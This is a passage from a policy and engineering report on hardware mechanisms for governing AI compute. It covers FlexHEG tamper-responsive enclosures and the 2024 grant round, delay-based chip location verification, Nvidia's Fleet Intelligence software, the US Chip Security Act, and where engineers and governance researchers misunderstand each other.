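Automatic destruction also creates a new danger for the owner, since a hostile government might try to trigger it remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design that keeps the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, which accepts updates from outside. The governments that can change the rules would then have no channel for ordering the chip's destruction.

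### What the grantees have shown

By late 2026, none of the three companies had published easily findable measurements of a FlexHEG enclosure. This matters most for TamperSec, which describes its product as secure enclosures for AI hardware. The secrecy exception may partly explain the lack of measurements, but TamperSec could publish useful results without revealing its design. Potential customers would want to know the smallest intrusion the enclosure can detect, how quickly it reacts, how often it raises a false alarm and how much hotter it makes the chip.

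There is also little public record of the other grantees' work. Earendil, the University of Southern California, Oregon State and Worcester Polytechnic have no readily findable output that credits the round. This is only weak evidence that they produced nothing, because academic papers often appear well after the work is done, and some may mention the grant only in the acknowledgements or not at all. The awards list gives only general support as the purpose of the grants to Mila and the Center for AI Safety, and neither grant would pay for much hardware.

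Amodo Design, which received the largest single award, has said more about its work. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton (2026), who runs the company from Sheffield, writes that it is building a pilot for verifying inference, the everyday running of a trained model. The check is meant to show that a developer isn't secretly using the same servers to train a new model. Milton invites the UK government's AI Security Institute to try to disguise training as inference and see if the system detects this. He also mentions a computing cluster that Amodo has built for research. He gives no measurements, doesn't discuss enclosures and doesn't connect the pilot to the 2024 grant.

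The verification company Lucid Computing reports in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that Amodo's *Verification SitRep* found significant progress on algorithms but rated physical security and audits "not on track". Amodo was assessing a somewhat different approach, in which a verifier repeats parts of a computation to find out what kind of work it was. The rating is still informative because Amodo received the largest award in a funding round meant to bring tamper-resistant hardware close to practical use.

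The 12-month target looks far too ambitious in hindsight. The call asked for an enclosure that would respond to tampering, but Petrie and Aarne's later plan allowed up to three years even for one that would only reveal it.

### TamperSec looks for engineers

TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, advertised for engineers to build the company's product. He posted the jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. TamperSec wanted an electronic engineer to design sensor layers, networks of conducting tracks and shielding, and to test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. It also wanted an embedded systems engineer to write the firmware that measured the tracks' electrical properties. The jobs suggest that TamperSec was pursuing some form of mesh.

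The same advertisement described a product that "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips". TamperSec offered no test results to support this strong claim, and it was still hiring someone to design the sensor layers.

Neither engineering job required knowledge of AI policy. Even experience with tamper detection was only a bonus, perhaps because so few people have it. A third hire, in business development, would explain the technology to potential customers.

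TamperSec's undated advertisement *Cofounder* described almost the opposite profile. The new co-founder would build relationships with policymakers, grantmakers, regulators and investors. Knowledge of AI governance or national security would be a major advantage, and a technical background was welcome but optional. TamperSec was trying to bring both professions into one small company, where Happel would work alongside each new recruit.

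The recommended grant of $461,000 was small for this work. In San Francisco, the electronic engineer's salary was $120,000 to $150,000, the embedded engineer's $130,000 to $160,000 and the business lead's $110,000 to $140,000. At the middle of each range, the three would cost $405,000 a year before taxes and benefits, so the grant would have covered their pay for about 14 months, with nothing left for materials, laboratory time or Happel. Salaries in London were much lower, at £45,000 to £75,000 across the three jobs.

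### Later money and smaller prototypes

Tallinn also supported FlexHEG prototypes outside the main round. Longterm Wiki lists a $500,000 grant from him to Saturn Data in 2024 for this purpose. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, now closed, also covered enclosures.

The amounts are still small for hardware development. In August 2026, Milton estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million, on technical research into AI verification for international agreements. If his estimate included the whole 2024 round, worth a little over £3 million, that round made up at least a fifth of the total. He counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than three projects with more than five full-time staff. Milton has an interest in more funding, which he acknowledges.

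British public money has mostly funded written research rather than prototypes. ARIA commissioned the three-part FlexHEG report, and in 2026 Milton was still urging the AI Security Institute to start a verification team and run a grant round, possibly with ARIA. He thought a £10 million project would put the UK in the lead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's Hardware AI Governance Lab aims to bring together experts in computer architecture and governance to turn policy ideas into hardware designs and then early prototypes. This goal is more modest than TRL 6–7 and probably more realistic.

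Some designers have tried to rely less on protected chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that uses network taps to copy data travelling between servers, then analyses it in a separate auditing environment. The United States and China would not need to agree on a chip that both trusted, because the system controls what information leaves the auditing environment. The monitoring equipment would still need protection from the data centre's operator. Amodo also rated the work on ensuring that such taps are properly installed "not on track".

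Lucid is building a prototype on this smaller scale by adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100s each, at a government-funded research institute whose computers will keep doing their normal work. Lucid will use a replaceable server-management module and a programmable network card, two of the parts that Petrie and Aarne considered as places to put a guarantee processor. One target is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%.

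In the 2024 round, applicants proposed their own conditions for success. The institute hosting Lucid's prototype will write the test plan, and Lucid won't see it in advance. The institute's testers will try physical tampering and attacks on the software and network, and the two organisations have committed to publishing the results even if the system fails. Lucid allows 18 months for the project and says the result won't be good enough for a treaty. Nobody has yet worked out how to expand such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips.

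## Location verification, from research papers to chip makers and legislators

Location verification needs much less new equipment than a secure enclosure and is much closer to wide use. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence, software that checks which chips a customer has and where they are, covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By then Congress was close to requiring location checks.

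The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, can approve or refuse a sale but has no reliable way to find out where the chips go afterwards. Smugglers often import chips legally through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. AI Frontiers reports an estimate that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million.

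Inspections help only if the inspectors see the real equipment. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers. A cryptographic key inside a chip should be much harder to copy than a sticker, and location verification depends on that difficulty.

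The main early paper was IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024. Aarne had just led the CNAS report on governable chips, and the two thanked Kulp, Petrie, Heim and Fist for their input. Brass and Aarne took most of their methods from research on cloud storage, where customers want to know which country their data is in. That research usually assumed the adversary was a cloud company trying to save money, a much weaker one than a state-backed smuggling network.

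Brass and Aarne rejected satellite positioning as the main method. It can be accurate to a few metres, but the signals are weak inside data centres and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Looking up a chip's location from its internet address relies on records that are also easy to manipulate. Measuring delay is far less precise than satellite positioning, with errors of about 10 to 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake.

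Brass and Aarne also simplified the problem. Export controls mostly need evidence that a chip is *not* in a prohibited country, which is easier to get than finding a chip that could be anywhere. They thought a few dozen servers around the world would be enough, and estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Later estimates are higher: Avellar and Grunewald give up to $1 million for the firmware and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which Transformer breaks down as 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. This is still very little for a company like Nvidia.

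### How a delay limits distance

A landmark is a trusted server in a known place. It checks a chip like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and uses the chip's public key to check the signature.
4. It takes half the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The chip cannot be further away than the result.

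Suppose the signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, leaving at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. The chip is therefore at most about 1,500 km away if the signal could have travelled at the vacuum speed, or about 1,000 km if it went through fibre.

A cautious verifier uses the larger figure, 1,500 km, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The smaller figure assumes that the owner has nothing faster than fibre, but radio and laser links can carry signals at close to the vacuum speed.

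This caution makes more honest owners fail the check. If the nearest prohibited territory is 1,200 km from the landmark, a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds passes when the check assumes the fibre speed but fails when it assumes the vacuum speed, which requires a reply within 8 milliseconds. Based on some experiments with real internet delays, Brass and Aarne guessed that the stricter rule might fail to clear a chip in more than half of cases, even when the chip was fairly close to the landmark.

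Their worked example shows how much the choice matters. In it, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, the one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds. At the fibre speed, this puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark, which rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay is 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 km, so an official should investigate.

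At the vacuum speed, however, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the cautious rule would not clear this legal chip. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, which is why the number and positions of landmarks matter.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and an owner can add delay on purpose. Brass and Aarne found that the average delay between Seoul and Shanghai was slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore uses the round-trip time only to show that a chip is near the landmark, not that it is far away. Brass and Aarne suggest a time limit for each landmark. Missing the limit wouldn't prove a violation, but the chip's owner would have to provide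 other evidence of its location.

Some methods estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the speed of light in fibre, so an owner with an unusually direct private link can make those estimates wrong. The hard limit in the fourth step still holds as long as the verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum. The landmarks also need protection, because an attacker who took one over could falsify its timings.

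Verifying location is difficult near borders because the distances are short. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark in Gdańsk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip replied in less than 0.7 milliseconds.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a physicist, proposes putting the landmark inside the data centre. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) describes a trusted "sentinel" that queries every chip in the building. A reply within 10 microseconds means the chip is less than a mile away. To keep the cost down, he suggests the sentinel could be a locked-down iPhone connected to the data centre's network, since satellites can locate the phone.

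At this scale, the time a chip spends signing matters because it counts as travel time. A signature that takes 100 microseconds adds 15 km to the limit, which hardly affects a check on whether a chip is in Japan but would make a one-mile check impossible. Foster's version needs a chip that can sign extremely quickly, or a protocol that separates the timing from the signature.

### The key the owner must not have

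The measurement shows only that whatever holds the private key is near the landmark. If an owner copied the key out of the chip, another device could answer in the chip's place, and even careful timing would not reveal where the chip was.

James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already embedded in its processors. A firmware update might therefore be enough to deploy location checks, but the key's presence doesn't show how well it would withstand an owner with laboratory equipment and several years to work on it. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, location checks need only a device that can reliably prove its identity, not a full FlexHEG, but they would be much more trustworthy if the device's key had better physical protection.

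In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Happel is the founder of TamperSec, the enclosure company, and they warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but a regulator would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, including ones that had aged or were running hot.

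*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document with the same title as the IAPS paper, points out that most AI chips can't run the whole exchange with the landmark themselves, so the server's main processor has to do it for them. The main processor must be able to pass on messages the AI chip has signed, but not to sign any itself. Newer products that package the two processors together help a little, because the processors can't be far apart.

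The design document draws on interviews with seven professors, including Ari Juels of Cornell, AbdelRahman Abdou of Carleton and Katharina Kohls of Ruhr University Bochum, but states that it doesn't represent their views. Several of the seven had published on locating internet devices, a specialty largely missing from the hardware-security workshop of August 2024. O'Gara and colleagues also drew on this literature, citing Kohls and Diaz's method of searching for the location that best fits the distances from several landmarks.

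### Measurements on the internet and on real chips

The design document calibrates landmarks against one another to get more useful distance estimates than the speed of light alone allows. The landmarks' positions are known, so the delays between them show how delay relates to distance in each region. A curve that about 95% of these measurements fall below serves as the maximum distance for a given delay. To check a chip, each landmark measures the delay about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, since congestion can only slow a reply.

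This improves precision but gives up the physical guarantee, because about one measurement in 20 falls outside the curve even without cheating. The design document therefore recommends repeating the check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings continue.

The document cites research that located devices in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a similar result in the United States using 450 landmarks. Those tests used ordinary internet devices. They are relevant because an AI chip's reply travels over the same networks, but they didn't test the chip's key or the server that relays its messages.

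Tests on AI chips are fewer and less well documented. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that verification wouldn't need a special network. Avellar and Grunewald also mention an H100 prototype, which they call rudimentary. Neither account names the team or gives an error in kilometres, so the demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange but not how accurately the method can locate it.

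*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a test that used 167 landmarks from the measurement network of RIPE, the European internet registry. The test placed an Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a newer B200 within 44 km. With an error of 270 km, the test could distinguish a chip in Japan from one in China, but not a chip in Gdańsk from one in Kaliningrad.

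The test didn't use a manufacturer's key, because the method is for customers who rent chips and can't access one. It identified each chip by the pattern of delays inside it, an approach similar to Tee and Happel's. The certificate is meant for cooperative hosts, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would work against a smuggler.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

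In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. Meanwhile, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained back doors. Nvidia said they did not, and argued publicly against back doors, kill switches and spyware. It worried about losing business if foreign customers stopped trusting chips that the US government had ordered it to track.

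But *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's reply to the bill's critics, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It also quotes the company's view that software features under the user's control are not hardware back doors. Nvidia's public objection was thus mainly to compulsory controls inside the hardware.

Nvidia was soon showing its own version in private. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, the same principle Brass and Aarne had recommended. The update uses the chip's confidential-computing features. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support two older generations. The company presented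 the software as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips.

An optional tool helps a company that wants to prove its honesty, but smugglers can choose not to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that BIS could audit the identity and location of their chips, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. It did not disclose penalties for customers that failed to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

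US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says that it obeys export-control law.

The new rule goes further than anything the company had accepted before, but it might not cover a shell company that buys servers to resell them, because such a company is not a cloud provider. Nvidia also both sells the chips and runs the landmarks, so Petrie's 2024 argument for independent testing applies here too.

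### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster joined Republican Bill Huizenga and others on an identical House bill. A July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require the Secretary of Commerce "to issue standards with respect to chip security mechanisms". The bill's central requirement is that advanced chips have a location verification mechanism before export. The version that Avellar and Grunewald quote calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, without specifying one.

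The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Super Micro indictment the week before had given the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last legislator to approve adding the bill to the final defence package. The bill had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has done so every year for half a century.

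Trade associations opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025 several, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked for a full review of its technical feasibility. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Yet Foster told MIT Technology Review, whose report Infobae summarises, that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

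The associations want proof that location verification works at global scale before any law requires its deployment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects that only deployment could provide that proof. The objection is reasonable, and location verification is hard to call "infeasible" now that Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because Nvidia has not released figures on how often the tool fails to clear honest customers or how well it resists dishonest ones.

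Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features would make the chips less secure. The Action Fund replies that the software would use attestation features already in the chips and would have no access to customers' data. This design limits the risk but doesn't remove it, because new firmware can contain new flaws.

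On privacy, the Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would hold the location data unless they found evidence of diversion, and it expects the data to be accurate to about 50 miles. But accuracy depends on where the landmarks are, and Foster's sentinel would locate a chip to within a mile. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private arrangement, in which the device works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The device could also delay its replies so that they prove no more than the regulator needs.

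The Action Fund overstates one of its arguments when it claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The sentence it quotes only rules out interpreting the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a different law could require one.

### Where the law and the method differ

Foster is the clearest link between the engineering and the legal text. He spoke about the bill on 31 May 2025, the first day of FAR.AI's Washington conference, and said he had spent more time than he should have reading Nvidia's manuals. By his account, the bill makes location checks compulsory but only orders a study of time-limited licences, the mechanism that Kulp's team and Petrie had worked on. This fits the state of the engineering, since location checks could probably run on existing chips, but nobody had yet shown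 a licensing mechanism that a determined owner could not bypass.

The influence of the other researchers is harder to establish. The bill's supporters describe the same delay-based method as Brass and Aarne, cite the H100 prototypes and make the same argument that a software update would be enough, but this doesn't show that an engineer drafted any particular clause.

In some respects the bill requires more than the method can deliver. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, when a chip is in a crate and cannot respond to a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald accept that delay-based checks would miss diversion at this stage. A regulator could still notice that a chip had never reported from its destination, but only with a list of where each chip should be. Foster says the bill would require manufacturers and distributors to keep such a database. For chips that never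 respond, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a much simpler test. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

Companies would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, and it isn't obvious when a slow reply becomes credible evidence. A company that reported every slow reply would overwhelm BIS with false alarms, but if it waited for proof, the chips could be gone by the time it reported them. The design document sensibly advises looking for a consistent pattern, but the Commerce Department would still have to set a numerical threshold for one.

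The deadline is also tight. Transformer reports that it falls 180 days after the bill becomes law, while a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years. IAPS estimated that a location system using the existing keys might take as little as six months. The deadline is therefore just about realistic for a firmware update, but leaves no time to improve the key's physical protection.

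In other ways the bill requires less than the method offers. Trade associations complained that many data centres have no internet connection, so the bill also accepts on-site audits, inventories, and certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips. Some legitimate customers need these options, but the options also let a company comply without any cryptographic check, using the kind of evidence that the Super Micro defendants allegedly faked. Cost may limit how many companies choose them, since Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found the signal-based option to be the cheapest.

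The bill also would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check for a valid licence before it connects. In his 2025 talk he suggested dividing the signing key among six countries so that any four could issue a licence, which is the k-of-n rule from the FlexHEG design. He also noted that licences work only if nobody can bypass secure boot, and he could not tell from Nvidia's public documents whether a debugging mode in its chips could bypass it.

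## Where the two groups misunderstood each other, and what helped

Foster could not tell from Nvidia's public documents whether a customer could get around secure boot, presumably because Nvidia didn't write them for governance researchers. Engineers and governance researchers often misunderstand each other in a similar way. Governance researchers think about what a regulator could do with a feature, while engineers want to know what its designers expected it to withstand.

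Participants have published few accounts of their arguments with each other. Most of the engineering objections come from reports that engineers and governance researchers wrote together, or from outside critics. Some misunderstandings become clear only when one compares texts, and the two groups may never have argued about them in person.

### "Existing chips already have this"

Governance researchers who want quick results have good reason to look for features that AI chips already have. Kulp's team found performance counters and attestation in Nvidia's H100. Longview Philanthropy pointed out that standard hardware security features already stop iPhone owners from installing unapproved apps and limit cryptocurrency mining on some Nvidia chips. The engineering objection is that none of these examples shows how well a feature would work against an owner who wants to defeat it.

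Drawing on the RAND paper, Ansari explains that the H100's confidential computing relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, and that a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor verifies the chip's attestation report. Nvidia designed this for cloud customers who share hardware without trusting one another. Kulp's team warned that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Academic researchers showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access could defeat widely used TEEs, but the manufacturers had said that their products do not protect against such attacks. This exclusion is normal in the industry, and Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, a trade body, for the view that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope.

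Performance counters have a similar problem. Programmers reset a counter just before the part of a program they want to measure, but being resettable makes the counter useless to a regulator. Removing the reset would annoy the chip maker's customers, so the chip maker would probably have to add a second, protected counter.

The two professions seem to disagree little about this. In January 2024, CNAS warned that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Sixteen months later, O'Gara and colleagues made much the same point about TEEs, counters and secure memory. The policy reports and the joint report both include this caveat, and there is no readily available example of a participant denying it. Misunderstanding is more likely when someone repeats the list of existing features without the caveat.

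Ansari also notes that the confidential computing then available on AI chips did not support workloads spread across several chips, while a large training run uses thousands. He concludes that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are better suited to limited checks on one chip until manufacturers solve this.

It helped to consider each part separately and ask what would have to change. For TEEs, O'Gara and colleagues suggest designs that don't share a cache (a small, fast memory) with the rest of the chip, since shared caches are a common source of leaks. A more radical option is a chip that runs everything inside the TEE, leaving no untrusted software to keep out. They also propose regular audits against a version of the FIPS security standards adapted to AI hardware. An official could then ask which tests a part had passed, which is much more informative than asking whether the chip has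 a TEE.

### Secure against whom?

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* says effective rules require assurance that "no credible efforts would be able to flout" them. A policymaker can reasonably want this, but an engineer can't design a device to meet it without knowing whose efforts count as credible. A smuggler and a government laboratory could both make a credible attempt, and stopping the laboratory would be far more expensive.

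No engineer has publicly complained about that sentence, as far as is easily findable, so this misunderstanding is an inference from the texts. Later documents were more specific. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepted designs that a state could defeat at a high enough price per chip, and Longview directed its money at covert attackers. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Most realistic threat | What Ansari wants from the defence |
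|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding licence costs or reporting | Flaws in software and licence checks, or disguised workloads | Make evasion cost more than compliance, mostly with existing techniques |
| A well-funded group outside government | Physical attacks on selected devices | Make evasion cost more than compliance, with added physical protection |
| A state with a specialised laboratory | Alteration of individual chips, or a compromised supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find later |

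Ansari sorts attackers by who they are and what they can do, while the CNAS scheme sorts them by how much they spend and how much they fear discovery. An engineer needs both kinds of information, because the same state laboratory might work covertly while its government belongs to a treaty and openly after the government leaves.

Naming the attacker also changes what the engineer has to protect. Ansari thinks that even a state would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would appear in every chip. A seal on the finished product would not expose such a back door, because nobody would have to open the product to insert it. Ilhan and colleagues therefore built their threat model around the stages from design to manufacturing and argue for several layers of defence.

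Ansari's criticism of the embedded off-switch shows why the type of attacker matters in practice. Petrie allowed about 40,000 transistors for each security block. Ansari considers this tight once the designer adds protection against side channels and deliberately induced faults, judging by what such protection requires in smartcards and payment terminals. He doesn't give a corrected figure, but even if each block were twice as large, 10,000 of them would use 800 million transistors, or 1% of an H100's total, so they would probably still fit. His point about the extra power and design effort is harder to dismiss, since neither he nor Petrie estimates them.

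The terms for tampering caused similar confusion. O'Gara and colleagues' workshop report separates tamper-proof, tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-respondent measures, so a policymaker can ask for one without asking for all of them. But people still mix them up. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecaster's overview that estimates timelines from early 2026, explains "tamper-proof" as "very difficult to tamper with", which the workshop report would call tamper-resistant. It also describes the FlexHEG enclosure as tamper-proof, although Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably break into the best existing enclosures.

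Specialists also use these terms inconsistently. O'Gara and colleagues define their terms carefully but later call a memory that erases itself under attack "tamper-proof", when by their own definition it is tamper-respondent. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, then uses the word for the FlexHEG enclosure. A glossary helps only if people keep checking their drafts against it. Writing out the requirement may be more reliable, for example that an inspector should be able to spot an opened server within five minutes.

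### What "feasible" means

CNAS said in 2024 that much of the technology for on-chip governance was already on sale. Ansari reports that Sastry and colleagues, in a survey of compute governance from the same year, called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven". Both could be right. Intel already sells feature licences, for instance, but they do not show that a licence could restrain an owner with a government's budget.

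Ansari also quotes the FlexHEG designers as confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though early versions might have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. Brass and Aarne called software-based location checks feasible and fairly cheap in the near future. They meant an update to existing chips, while the FlexHEG designers meant that they saw no fundamental obstacle to building some version of their device. A legislator who read both statements might wrongly expect the two mechanisms to arrive together.

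This disagreement is on record, because Ansari complains directly that the literature describes proposals at very different stages of readiness as though they were equally mature. He rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels (TRLs):

| Rating | TRL | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Inspecting data centres, using cloud companies' billing records |
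| Near-term | 4–6 | Locating chips with software, keeping a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Tamper-resistant meters, FlexHEG, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Limiting networking inside the chip, requiring several governments to approve a training run |

Ansari took the more cautious view where his sources disagreed. He ranked networking limits inside the chip, including RAND's fixed set, lowest. He ranked limits on the equipment around the chip higher and classed them as near-term.

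The most useful ratings are the ones Ansari splits by setting. Researchers have trained classifiers that use data on power, networks and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari therefore rates workload classification as currently deployable where the cloud company and its customers cooperate. But nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on customers who were trying to disguise their work, so Ansari rates a version that could resist them as only near-term. With separate ratings, an engineer can call the mechanism feasible in the first setting and unproven in the second.

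The scale has weaknesses. "Currently deployable" includes working prototypes, so it does not always mean that someone can buy the mechanism. Ansari also rates identity checks on cloud customers as near-term and remote disablement as politically speculative. The obstacles there are legal and diplomatic, which a TRL isn't designed to measure. The ratings are his own judgements from published work, not a survey of experts, and he acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

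Ansari also runs into the problem he set out to fix. His table lists using TEEs to verify AI work on accelerators as still requiring R&D. But for domestic regulation, he recommends TEE attestation as part of a group he describes as "either currently deployable or near-term". Simple attestation of one chip may fit that description, but a regulator who hadn't read the table would wrongly think that verifying a whole training run does too.

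Estimates of development time are confusing for much the same reason. Ansari's estimate of 18 months to four years and the four to eight years that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives for fully tamper-proof mechanisms both come from the CNAS report. The forecaster also sets out three stages, so anyone who asks when hardware-enabled mechanisms will be ready should expect at least three answers. The stages are firmware updates that could arrive in months but give weak guarantees, tamper-evident hardware for places that inspectors can visit, and tamper-proof hardware for everywhere else.

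A successful demonstration doesn't mean a device is ready to deploy. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an early FlexHEG prototype was demonstrated successfully in November 2024, but the device was still not ready for deployment and its development had apparently stalled. A readiness scale helps because its ratings depend on where the prototype worked and under what conditions. But every component can reach level 6 before anyone has connected them, so it should be clear whether a rating applies to a part or to the complete system. The 2024 memo rated individual FlexHEG components between 2 and 6, while Ansari puts the whole device at 2–3.

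### The price of a false alarm

A regulator wants a chip to stop working if someone opens its enclosure. A data-centre operator also wants to know how often the chip will stop when nobody has touched it, a concern O'Gara and colleagues recorded.

As an illustration, if the enclosures raised one false alarm per chip every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false alarms a day. Meta's interruptions while training Llama 3, scaled up to the same number of chips, would come to about 54 a day, so the enclosures would increase interruptions by half. If each false alarm permanently disabled a chip, the operator would lose a tenth of the cluster every year.

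It is more useful to work backwards from the false alarm rate the operator will tolerate. If that is one a month across 100,000 chips, each enclosure can give only one every 8,300 years on average. That rate is very difficult to demonstrate with a prototype. Even if the true rate were ten times too high, a company running 1,000 enclosures for a year would have about a 30% chance of seeing no false alarms.

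Good security advice, such as Petrie and Aarne's preference for several independent sensors, can make this worse. With five sensors, each as reliable as in the first example, the cluster would have about 137 false alarms a day. Requiring two sensors to agree would cut that number sharply, but an attacker could then get past the system by fooling only four of the five. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that protective measures should both cross-check and trigger one another, but they don't work out how to balance the two.

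One suggestion for allowing ordinary maintenance is to put a large battery outside the protected area and smaller ones inside. If a technician removed the outer battery, the inner ones would trigger a response only after enough time had passed for a normal replacement. Designers would have to make sure that this delay didn't help an intruder as much as it helped the operator.

False alarms are only one of the operating problems. Machines that developers keep off the internet for security will have trouble answering location checks or receiving licences, and some enclosures stop technicians from reaching broken parts. O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms to accommodate developers' preferences where possible, but accept that designers won't be able to satisfy all of them.

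No policy author seems to have argued that these costs don't matter, so the misunderstanding is an inference from what some proposals leave out. Ansari's paper is supposed to test policy ideas against engineering reality, but he admits that it does not cover chip area, power consumption or manufacturing complexity as economic costs. None of the ten people who wrote the workshop report worked for a chip maker or a data-centre operator. RAND's April workshop had included people from the AI and chip industries, and Petrie and Aarne later listed data-centre operations among the skills their enclosure project needed. Involving operators is probably the most practical remedy, because they can tell the designers which failures are merely annoying and which would make their company refuse to buy the chip.

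### Verification, copy protection and back doors

Aarne and Petrie describe FlexHEG as a way to make verifiable claims about what a chip has done and will do. They say this helps countries that don't trust each other reach an agreement. To a security engineer, FlexHEG may look more like a device controlled by someone other than its owner, and the best-known use of such devices is copy protection.

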